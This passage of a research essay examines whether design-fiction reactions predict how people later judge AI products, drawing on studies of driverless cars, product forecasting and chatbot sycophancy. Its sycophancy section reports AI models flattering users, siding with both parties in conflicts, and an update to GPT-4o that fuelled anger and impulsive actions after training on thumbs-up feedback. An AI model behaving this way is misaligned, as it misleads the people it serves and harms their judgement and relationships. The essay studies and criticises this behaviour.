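If preferences can also change with use, a failed prediction has two possible parts. Let *J*(*x*, *p*) be the rating that a person with preferences *p* gives to living with a product *x*. After the film, the daughter rates the life she imagines, *x*₀, by her present preferences, *p*₀. A year later she rates the life she has had, *x*₁, by the preferences she has by then, *p*₁. The difference between the two ratings is

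*J*(*x*₀, *p*₀) − *J*(*x*₁, *p*₁) = [*J*(*x*₀, *p*₀) − *J*(*x*₁, *p*₀)] + [*J*(*x*₁, *p*₀) − *J*(*x*₁, *p*₁)].

The first bracket is the forecasting error, which comes from imagining the product wrongly. The second is the change in her preferences. Suppose she rates the alerts at 80 after the film and 45 after a year. If she had known exactly what the year would be like, she would have rated them 60 by her original preferences. The drop of 35 then consists of a forecasting error of 20, the only part that counts against her first answer, and a preference change of 15.

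The two parts can also cancel out. After the film, the daughter might rate the alerts at 50, though she would have rated them at 30 if she had pictured the coming year accurately. If she then grows so used to checking on her father that she rates them at 50, her two ratings match. A researcher would record a successful prediction, even though she imagined the product inaccurately and using it changed what she wanted.

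Nobody can observe the middle rating directly, because by the time she knows what the year is like, she has already lived through it. Researchers can look for clues instead. When people revise a specific belief, such as how judgemental strangers are, and their choice changes with it, they have probably corrected a forecasting error. When they want something more while enjoying it less, a change in preference is more plausible. If preferences are partly constructed, even *p*₀ depends partly on which considerations the film and the interviewer brought to mind.

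### Several judgements in use

Judging imagined reactions by whether they match people's judgements in use is justified only if users have a single judgement to match, that judgement is the right one about what people want, and viewers of the fiction are answering the same question as users.

Users often have more than one judgement of a system. The people who liked the friendly AI less but wanted it more had two at once, and a film audience's reaction could not match both. Judgements also change once people learn how the AI's advice turned out. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asked eight people to rate a chatbot's answers straight after a conversation. If a later email on a related subject suggested that they had acted on the advice, the extension asked whether they would now rate the answers differently. The second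 rating came about two days after the first on average.

Trust fell between the first and second ratings in 32 of 71 pairs and rose in 8. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Her first rating could not have reflected that experience.

The evidence is weak because most of the conversations were about homework, trust was the only quality whose change reached statistical significance, and asking people whether they have changed their minds may encourage them to do so. But the example shows why any account of "judgement in use" has to state when people made the judgement. People first rate an answer on how it looks, and once they have acted on it, their rating can also reflect whether it was true.

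### When users like being flattered

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than they deserve. It is a problem for anyone who treats users' ratings as the true measure of good behaviour, because the agreement or flattery that misleads people can also make them rate an answer highly.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy with both imagined and real conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being the person who had behaved badly, and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The AI took the participant's side in half the cases. The table shows the difference this made.

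| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The imagined conflicts predicted the direction of every effect. They also matched the effects on approval and intended use exactly in percentage terms, but overestimated the effects on what people thought about the quarrel by more than a factor of two. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, which may explain the gap, but the experiments also differed in length and format. Both used real AI text, so they do not test whether people can imagine an AI's behaviour.

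People in the second experiment may have preferred the flattering AI because the alternative was so harsh, as the researchers had told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with one that challenged the user and one that neither agreed nor disagreed. After three short exchanges with each, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

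That majority does not mean that more flattery is always more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the ordinary version scored 4.41. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users much of the time.

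In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's ratings improved as responses went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the responses became sycophantic. In personal relationship conflicts, though, the most extreme flattery seemed warmer again. These experiments suggest that people dislike an AI that withholds all support, and that flattery beyond ordinary agreement does little to improve their ratings.

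These results don't show that people prefer falsehoods either. Naveed and Fain note that in an earlier international survey, people asked what they expect of AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In separate tests, they repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions. After the challenges, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. But the people who rated the models were discussing matters of opinion and never saw those tests. The instructions changed both the accurate version's tone and its willingness to disagree, so the raters may have disliked its tone.

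Users also lacked information they would have cared about. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic AI as objective and fair about as often as they did the other one. Naveed and Fain showed the models 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. The strongly sycophantic version cleared both parties of blame in 63% of the conflicts, and even the ordinary version did so in 25%. A user who saw only the response to her own side would have no way to know that the model had also cleared the other party.

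Sycophancy may have harms that appear only later, which someone who picks an AI after three exchanges can't take into account. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a study of 1,364 people in which participants discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, apart from a group that used no AI. Users of the sycophantic version consistently felt more understood than users of the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm.

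### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced the same problem with ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

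Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that users with the update liked it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, which it later called "the wrong call".

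Users' ratings probably also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The expert testers had used the model too, and OpenAI says that user feedback after the release was among the signals that led to the withdrawal. The episode therefore doesn't show that people who judge from a distance judge better than people who use the product. The testers differed from the early users mainly in having a standard to compare the model with and more practice in noticing its habits. OpenAI decided that a model people liked could still be a bad one, but it has not shown that most users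 would have come to dislike the update, since it was fully available for only about three days.

### Reflection, experience and which one counts

The sycophancy research supports giving some weight to the judgements of people who haven't used a system. Suppose the home assistant tells the father that his daughter fusses too much, and tells the daughter that her father is careless. Each may give it five stars. A film can show both conversations, and its audience may well condemn the assistant for agreeing with everybody. Those viewers would disagree with both users without having mispredicted anything, because they have seen both conversations and each user has seen only one. They also don't need comfort from the assistant at that moment, and using it hasn't changed what they want.

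*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that people can come to regret having their immediate preferences satisfied, and may later approve of something that felt like a sacrifice at the time. One of its tests is therefore whether a person endorses the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. This test would count against an assistant that a family enjoyed for the first month but then regretted using for years.

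Using a system may change the preferences people later use to judge it. A person who has become attached to a relationship-seeking AI might endorse the process that led to the attachment. The same process might have horrified her beforehand, and it isn't obvious why her later judgement should decide the matter. Researchers can at least use a design fiction to record what people think before the product influences them. If a company later points to happy users, that record could show whether the product met their existing wants or changed them.

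When people look back, however, they may give reasons that had little to do with what they chose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 66% of people mentioned urgency when they explained afterwards why they had wanted an AI's help, compared with 20% of the explanations they gave at the time. Urgency had almost no connection with their choices, while the effort a task required had a strong one. The paper slightly overstates the importance of people ranking urgency above effort, since the two average ranks were nearly equal. But the later explanations clearly matched the behaviour less well than the immediate ones.

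People judging from a distance also lack much of what users know. In 2023 they underestimated how a chatbot would make them feel, and they also expected strangers to be more judgemental than the strangers turned out to be. The users who warmed to the formal AI over four weeks learned something they couldn't have learned from a first impression. A viewer who finds the home assistant's plain weekly summary cold might discover by the second month that it is all she needs. The person who has to live with a product also has some claim to decide whether it suits her, even if she can't defend her taste to others.

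I'd be wrong to let either side win outright, because they are often answering different questions.

A film audience's answer about whether families will leave the alert on is right only if it matches what families do. People who have received six messages a week should judge whether that many is annoying. High ratings from both the father and the daughter do not settle whether an assistant may privately agree with each of them, because that question is about how it should treat them.

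The answers are still relevant to one another. If every family turns the alert off, an audience has much less reason to believe that it protects older people, because nobody receives it. And if people learn that the assistant agrees with everybody, they may stop enjoying its agreement.

The claim that reflection and experience answer different questions can also be used to excuse any design fiction that fails to predict behaviour. A researcher whose participants said they would use the alerts, and then did not, could claim afterwards that she had been studying their considered values. She therefore has to say beforehand which question she is asking. If she is asking about values, she needs evidence that participants considered their answers, and the fact that they haven't used the product doesn't show that they did. People who have just watched a three-minute film have had little time to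 reflect, and their objections to the alert may be first impressions that they would drop after a night's sleep or after hearing the daughter's side of the story.

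## Whether more realistic simulations help, and how to test a design fiction

If a three-minute film leaves viewers with little more than a first impression, researchers could make the fiction more like real use. The daughter could receive the home assistant's alerts on her own phone for a weekend instead of watching an actress receive them. This would cost more than a film, and it would correct only some of the errors that make imagined reactions differ from later judgements.

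### Which errors realism can reduce

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The science fiction science method*, propose studying future technologies with controlled experiments. They want to escape the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about its effects. In their method, which they call "science fiction science", researchers put present-day people into a simulated future, vary one feature of it at random, and record what participants do as well as what they say. Unlike most design fiction studies, these experiments always compare different versions of the future.

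Rahwan and colleagues describe three threats to the results. Participants may not react as real users would, because they have to imagine their feelings about an unfamiliar product in an unfamiliar world. Researchers may depict the wrong technology. Surveys about 20 years ago, for example, asked people how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that improved their thinking, but the field then developed in other directions. Society may also change before the technology arrives, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

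Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that realism helps mainly with the first of these threats. A family that lives with a simulated assistant for a week doesn't have to imagine the interruptions. But the trial can't show whether manufacturers will build that assistant, or whether reporting on one's parents will seem normal by the time they do.

Extra detail may even make researchers more likely to depict the wrong product. A written vignette can say that the assistant "tells his daughter", which stays accurate whether the real assistant texts or calls her. A film has to show one or the other. If it shows a call, viewers who dislike the alert may be objecting to the call rather than to the daughter being told.

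Rahwan and colleagues recommend modest topics to limit the errors that realism can't fix. The technology should be nearly ready, and they suggest at least level 4, a small-scale prototype, on NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity. The technology's effects should be moderate and appear quickly. For example, an experiment could examine which traits parents would select in an embryo, but not how later generations would treat people without those traits. For AI, they advise studying narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or medical triage, instead of the transformation of civilisation.

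The home assistant fits this advice, but a society in which AI has replaced every doctor does not, even if the simulated clinic is convincing. The advice is sensible, but it steers researchers towards products that a company could soon test with real customers. Simulations are least trustworthy for distant technologies, which nobody can yet test that way.

### Mock apps, hidden operators and staged futures

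Rahwan and colleagues rank simulations by realism, from a written description to a complete artificial environment. The last column of the table gives a home-assistant version of each type.

| Type of simulation | Example | Version for the home assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text vignette | People read a list of possible risks of nanotechnology and say which is most important to avoid | A paragraph about a missed tablet |
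| Description with pictures or sound | People look at drawings of an unavoidable crash and decide what the car should do | The film or the manufacturer's leaflet |
| Virtual or augmented reality | People face the same kind of crash in a virtual car | A virtual kitchen in which the assistant speaks |
| Staged situation | People take orders from a robot boss | A hidden operator sends alerts to a real family for a weekend |
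| Staged environment | People live in a simulated Mars base | A family lives in a test flat for a month |

Mock apps are a cheap way to make a design fiction more realistic than a film. In one experiment, Longoni and Cian showed participants an app that supposedly gave recommendations from an AI master chocolatier. A mock app can't do everything the real product would, but people already know how to use apps, and researchers can record their behaviour without interrupting them with a questionnaire. With a mock version of the home assistant, researchers could see whether a participant opens an alert or mutes it, although she risks nothing by muting it if the father is imaginary.

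In a Wizard of Oz study, participants interact with a machine that seems to act by itself, but a hidden person controls it. Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined this technique with speculative workshops in *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*. They showed a robotic wall that can bend itself into a shelf or an awning to 20 people with experience in architecture or design, then asked them to sketch future uses for it. In a second study, 12 people carried out tasks with the wall while a hidden operator moved it.

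In the workshops, wanting the wall to act on its own initiative conflicted with wanting to stay in charge of it. During the tasks, people expected the wall to work out things they had never told it. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that effective control may require giving the wall the kind of agency "that users sometimes claim to distrust". People who say that the home assistant must always ask first might likewise expect it to know not to ask at three in the morning. But the two studies of the wall had different aims, so they can't show whether any individual's stated preference changed.

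Hidden operators also introduce bias, because a person picks up hints that the finished product may miss. Participants could therefore judge a better assistant than the one they will get. To prevent this, the operator has to follow the product's rules, including the ones that lead to mistakes. Language models can now handle many of the conversations that once needed an operator, but a prototype built on one model may still behave differently from the final product.

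Two other methods trade depth against variety in opposite ways. In user enactments, participants act out a situation in a staged setting, often with prototypes and hidden operators, and then reflect on it. In speed dating, researchers show groups a rapid series of future scenarios and note their reactions. Speed dating could cover a dozen ways of handling a missed dose in an afternoon, while an enactment might cover two in enough depth for the annoyance to show. A team could use speed dating to choose which behaviours to enact.

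A working prototype can also distract people from the question being studied. For *Letters from the Future*, Luria and Candy (2022) first tried to build prototypes of social agents, such as a tutor for schoolchildren. They gave this up partly because a prototype would have drawn attention to details such as the agent's appearance and voice. Instead, they posted letters from three imagined futures to the homes of 15 researchers to get them thinking about ethical problems. Luria and Candy say they were not seeking replicable results. A letter was probably the better choice for their purpose, but it could not have shown whether a family would get used to the tutor.

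Experiential design fiction lets people use the imagined product inside its story. In *Experiencing the Future Mundane*, Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2024) built a future living room in which AI adapts a film to its audience using their personal data and connected devices. They designed it as a breaching experiment, a sociological technique that disrupts an everyday routine so that people notice what they take for granted. To do this, they showed viewers parts of the technology that would normally stay hidden.

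That makes the simulation useful for finding concerns. A viewer might only think to mention that she expects her television not to study her after she sees it doing so. But the simulation is a poor way to estimate how many people would accept the service because, despite the real sofa and working screen, it shows people things that ordinary viewers would not see.

### What happened when driverless cars arrived

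Researchers questioned people about self-driving cars for years before anyone could hail a driverless taxi, so those early answers can be compared with reactions to real cars. Most imagined AI systems don't allow this comparison. In vignette studies published in 2016, Rahwan and colleagues found that people thought self-driving cars should save as many lives as possible, but would prefer to buy one that put its passengers first. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, people around the world looked at pictures of unavoidable crashes and chose whom the car should spare, making more than 40 million decisions in total.

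Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues later tested whether people would answer differently in a more lifelike crash (*How does the method change what we measure?*, 2019). They had 85 people choose which of two obstacles in the road to spare, once in realistic scenes and once in scenes made of text. About half used a virtual-reality headset and had roughly four seconds to decide, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In a second study, 93 people did both versions in headsets, sometimes with less than two seconds to respond.

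The format made little difference to the main results. Across the conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The clearest exception was in the second study, where people valued the elderly more in the realistic scenes than in the text. Sütfeld and colleagues note that earlier experiments found large differences between text and virtual reality. They point out that those experiments used dilemmas designed to set moral principles against each other, while theirs mostly asked people to compare victims.

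Format had more effect in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), which asked which considerations should guide an automated car. People who saw three-dimensional animations gave higher priority to physical damage and vulnerability, and lower priority to preserving the car, than people who saw simple drawings. The animations also had colour, movement and more background, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A strong preference, such as saving a child, may depend less on format than a judgement about how much weight to give each consideration.

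Even perfect agreement between text and virtual reality would show only that the two methods measure the same thing. Nobody gets hurt in either.

The Moral Machine researchers correctly foresaw driverless cars, and by 2024 Waymo was running a fully driverless taxi service in San Francisco. But passengers don't choose whom their taxi would hit, and very few will ever be in a crash that offers such a choice, so real rides provide almost no check on the Moral Machine's answers. Rahwan and colleagues report that this research informed policy recommendations and later laws. This shows that it had influence, but not that it predicted how anyone would judge driverless cars in use.

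Passengers in a driverless car can judge what the ride is like. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people in Guangzhou on their first ride in a commercial driverless taxi, for about 40 minutes. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Men's stated willingness to use and pay for such taxis rose by a similar amount, but women's did not rise significantly. The study included only ten women, so this difference is uncertain.

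These passengers seem to have trusted the taxi too little before the ride. The conditions were favourable, though, since two experimenters came along on every ride and nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues say that riding alone or failures on the road might lead to different results. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without a ride.

Trying a technology can increase people's trust in it without making them more willing to use it. In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (2018), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave 300 students a ride in a partly automated car. Afterwards, the students trusted self-driving cars more and expected them to be more useful and easier to use, but they were no more likely to say that they would use one. Expected ease of use predicted their intentions only after the ride. A researcher who surveyed them only beforehand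 would have concluded that ease of use didn't matter, which the students' answers soon afterwards contradicted.

Other research also suggests that experience changes what shapes people's opinions. In *Explaining acceptance and acceptability of connected automated vehicles*, Post, Ünal and colleagues measured opinions before and after a simulated drive. Safety was more closely related to opinions before the drive, while pleasure and practical value were more closely related afterwards. An older study of information technology, *IT Adoption Across Time* (Karahanna, Straub and Chervany, 1999), found that potential adopters based their attitudes on five features, including ease of use and the chance to try the technology first. Users based theirs only on the technology's usefulness and its effect on their image.

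More than nine in ten US adults had never ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), so most people still judge these cars without having used one. In a survey by the TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, people who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone. We can't conclude from this that riding makes people more comfortable, because people who already feel comfortable are more likely to ride.

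### Older forecasts for products nobody could buy

Companies had a commercial reason to check their forecasts long before designers took up AI. *Information Acceleration* (Urban, Hauser and colleagues, 1995) describes a computer simulation that gives customers the information they would have if a new product were already on sale. Customers can look around a virtual showroom, question a salesperson on video, watch adverts and read invented magazine reviews in any order, and after each one they estimate how likely they are to buy the product. The invented adverts and reviews are very close to diegetic prototypes.

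Urban and colleagues also corrected the level of their forecasts by putting a product with known sales through the same simulation. If people overstated their interest in that product by 10%, the researchers reduced the forecast for the new one accordingly. A design fiction study could do the same by including a familiar service, such as text-message reminders, alongside the home assistant. The correction works only if people exaggerate their interest in both products to the same degree, which is less plausible the stranger the new one is.

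Two of their tests compared a simulation with the real thing. In the first, they randomly assigned 177 buyers of sporty cars to a virtual or a physical showroom, and the two groups' stated chances of buying did not differ significantly. The second also found no significant difference in stated chances of buying, this time between doctors who discussed a new blood-testing machine with their own technician and doctors who watched a simulated technician. But only 37 medical practices took part in the second test, too few to rule out a sizeable difference, and both tests compared only stated intentions.

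The most relevant test compared a forecast with real sales. In 1992, Urban and colleagues used the method to predict monthly sales of a new camera, which launched in August 1993. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales.

| Forecast | Up to May 1994 | After May 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast from 1992 | 27% | 106% |
| Recalculated with the real price, advertising and distribution | 5% | 72% |
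| Also adjusted for the drop after a bad review | Unchanged | 11% |

The company had charged 30% to 50% more than planned and spent more on advertising. Then the magazine *Consumer Reports* published a much less favourable review than the invented one in the simulation. These changes resemble two of the threats that Rahwan and colleagues later described: the product in the shops differed slightly from the simulated one, and customers heard different things about it. A more realistic virtual shop would not have prevented either problem.

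The 5% figure is weak evidence because the researchers calculated it after the sales had taken place. The 11% figure is weaker still because they used those sales to work out the size of the adjustment. The original 27% error is the fairest measure of what the company could have known in advance, but it comes from a single camera and from the people who developed the method. Urban and colleagues consider it accurate enough for deciding whether to launch. The test did not measure whether buyers liked the camera once they had it.

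*Toward preprototype user acceptance testing of new information systems* (Davis and Venkatesh, 2004) came closer to measuring how people judge a system in use. In two field experiments, employees rated new workplace software before trying it, when they knew only what it was supposed to do. These early ratings of usefulness were close to the ratings people gave after trying the software, and they predicted intentions to use it and actual use up to six months after its introduction. Ratings of ease of use became stable and predictive only after people had tried the software.

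A leaflet might therefore let the daughter judge whether hearing about missed tablets would be useful, but not how easy the alerts would be to manage. The four-week British trial of AI companions fits this pattern, since ratings of helpfulness stayed steady while ratings of engagement shifted. Employees also know their jobs well, so they can more easily judge whether software would help. People have much less knowledge to draw on when they judge an AI therapist.

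Early intentions can still be a weak guide to what people do. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, researchers gave 107 people a one-hour introduction to a computer system and asked whether they intended to use it. The correlation between those intentions and use 14 weeks later was 0.35. When they asked again at the end of that period, the correlation was 0.63. Part of that rise may be due to learning, but by then people also knew how much they were already using the system.

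### The missing comparison

None of this research compared people's reactions to a design fiction with the same people's later judgement of the real system. A single search for such a study on the research-paper archive arXiv returned six results, including the review of scenario methods by Barnett and colleagues, but none appeared to make this comparison.

One search of one archive can't show that no such study exists. Design researchers publish in many places, and a company that ran the comparison might keep it private. Rahwan and colleagues also warn that experiments on future technologies are hard to find because they have no dedicated journals or standard keywords. Still, the comparison probably isn't common, because Barnett and colleagues had no category for it in their review.

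### How to run the test

The home assistant would be a suitable test case because researchers could build a simple version of it. They would recruit families in which an older parent takes a low-risk daily medicine and everyone agrees to try the device. All participants would first answer general questions about privacy, technology and family life. The researchers would then randomly assign each family to one of three groups.

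People in the fiction group watch films about the four ways of handling a missed dose and rate each behaviour. The vignette group rates the same behaviours after reading plain paragraphs with the same facts. Comparing these groups would show whether the story makes ratings more or less accurate. The remaining group sees no description of the assistant before the assistant arrives.

If this last group later judges the assistant differently from people who saw the films, the films have changed the opinions they were supposed to predict. The group's answers to the general questions also provide a baseline for the film ratings. If a general dislike of being monitored predicts who will turn off the alerts as accurately as the film ratings do, the films have added nothing to the prediction.

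The researchers should make more than one film for each behaviour, or the result may apply only to a particular script. They should also keep the participant's role the same throughout. In *Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction* (2022), people who responded to one fiction as consumers and as children of ageing parents gave varied answers and described dilemmas, while people who responded to another as citizens considering a petition were more consistently supportive. The fictions also differed in content, so role may not fully explain the difference. Still, if a participant answers first as a citizen and later as a daughter, researchers may mistake the effect of the new role for a change of mind.

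Each family then lives with each of the four settings for two weeks, in random order. If families used only the setting they had preferred in advance, they could not find out whether they had misjudged the others. At the end, they choose one setting to keep for three months. The device should have no default and make every setting equally easy to select, so that the choice does not depend on who can find the menu. Families rate each setting after its two weeks and rate the chosen one again after three months. The researchers also have to report how many families unplug the device, because leaving those families out would make the assistant look more popular than it was.

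If the answers will help decide how a real product works, the researchers can tell participants so beforehand in a consequentiality script. They must also be able to link each person's early answers to that person's later behaviour, as the Hungarian researchers who studied data donation could.

### Scoring level, order and drivers

The researchers score the level by taking the gap between advance approval and approval in use for each of the four behaviours, ignoring its sign, and averaging the gaps. The invented example in which approval reversed would score 40 points, although its average approval was the same in advance and in use.

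Four behaviours make six pairs. A person's order score is the number of pairs she ranks the same way in her early and later ratings. Random guessing would score three on average.

To score the drivers, researchers need to vary the same feature in both the fiction and real life. Half of the families could see or read a version in which the father signs an agreement about which doses the assistant may report, and their own father would then sign one too. The other families would have no agreement at either stage. Researchers could then compare the agreement's effect on imagined approval with its effect on approval in use. In this table of invented results, the agreement raises approval in use by 20 points.

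| Score | Films | Plain vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Level: average gap in approval | 25 points | 15 points |
| Order: pairs correct, out of six | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Drivers: effect of the agreement before use | 8 points | 18 points |

With these results, a designer who needed only a ranking could use either method. The vignettes would be a better guide to how many people would approve and to whether an agreement was worth adding. The films might still bring out a wider range of concerns, so the researchers should also count how many of the complaints from the months of use each group had already raised.

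Such a test needs far more people than most design fiction studies. If early ratings correlated with later ratings at 0.35 in the film group and 0.20 in the vignette group, the researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 30 people in the film group, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.35 would run from about −0.01 to 0.63, so they couldn't be sure that early ratings of the films predicted later ratings at all.

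The test would be much cheaper with a product that already exists but that few people have tried. Before forecasting sales of their new camera, Urban and colleagues tried their method on one that was already in the shops, using people who had not heard of it. Driverless taxis would work well today. Researchers could show people films in which the taxi chats to its passenger or shares its route with a relative, then, a week later, pay for them to take a series of rides with the same features.

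This test would remove the risk that the technology turns out differently or that society changes first, leaving only the question of whether people can predict their own reactions. If the films predicted reactions badly even then, there would be little reason to trust a film set in 2045. Good results would still not carry over to 2045, because both risks would apply again.

### Correcting for unreliable answers

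People's ratings vary a little from day to day for no important reason, and this noise makes a correlation look weaker than the link between their underlying opinions. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If researchers know the reliability of both measures, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

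corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.35, as it was for the early intentions in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*. With invented reliabilities of 0.7 for reactions to the film and 0.6 for judgement in use, the corrected correlation is 0.35 ÷ √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.54. Reactions to the film would then account for 29% of the variation in later judgements (0.54 squared) instead of 12%.

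The corrected figure estimates the correlation that a study with perfectly reliable questions would have found. A company that has only this film and this questionnaire has to rely on the uncorrected correlation of 0.35. The correction is useful for deciding whether to improve the questionnaire. A corrected value of 0.54 suggests that asking several questions instead of one could improve the forecast, whereas a value close to 0.35 would mean that better questions would hardly help.

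The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the reliabilities. It would be 0.66 if the reliability of judgement in use were 0.4 instead of 0.6, and 0.44 if that reliability were 0.9. Researchers often estimate reliability by asking the same question twice. But if they ask families a month apart, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a false alarm. Treating those changes as noise makes the reliability estimate too low and the correction too large. Asking again after a day or two would reduce this problem, although people might then remember their first answer.

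The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. People who give high ratings to everything will rate both the film and the assistant highly, which raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 100 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.51 for the observed 0.35, and from about 0.25 to 0.79 for the corrected value, even if the reliabilities are exactly right.

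The correction also doesn't account for a difference in average ratings. If everyone rates the real assistant exactly 30 points lower than the one in the film, the correlation is still 1.
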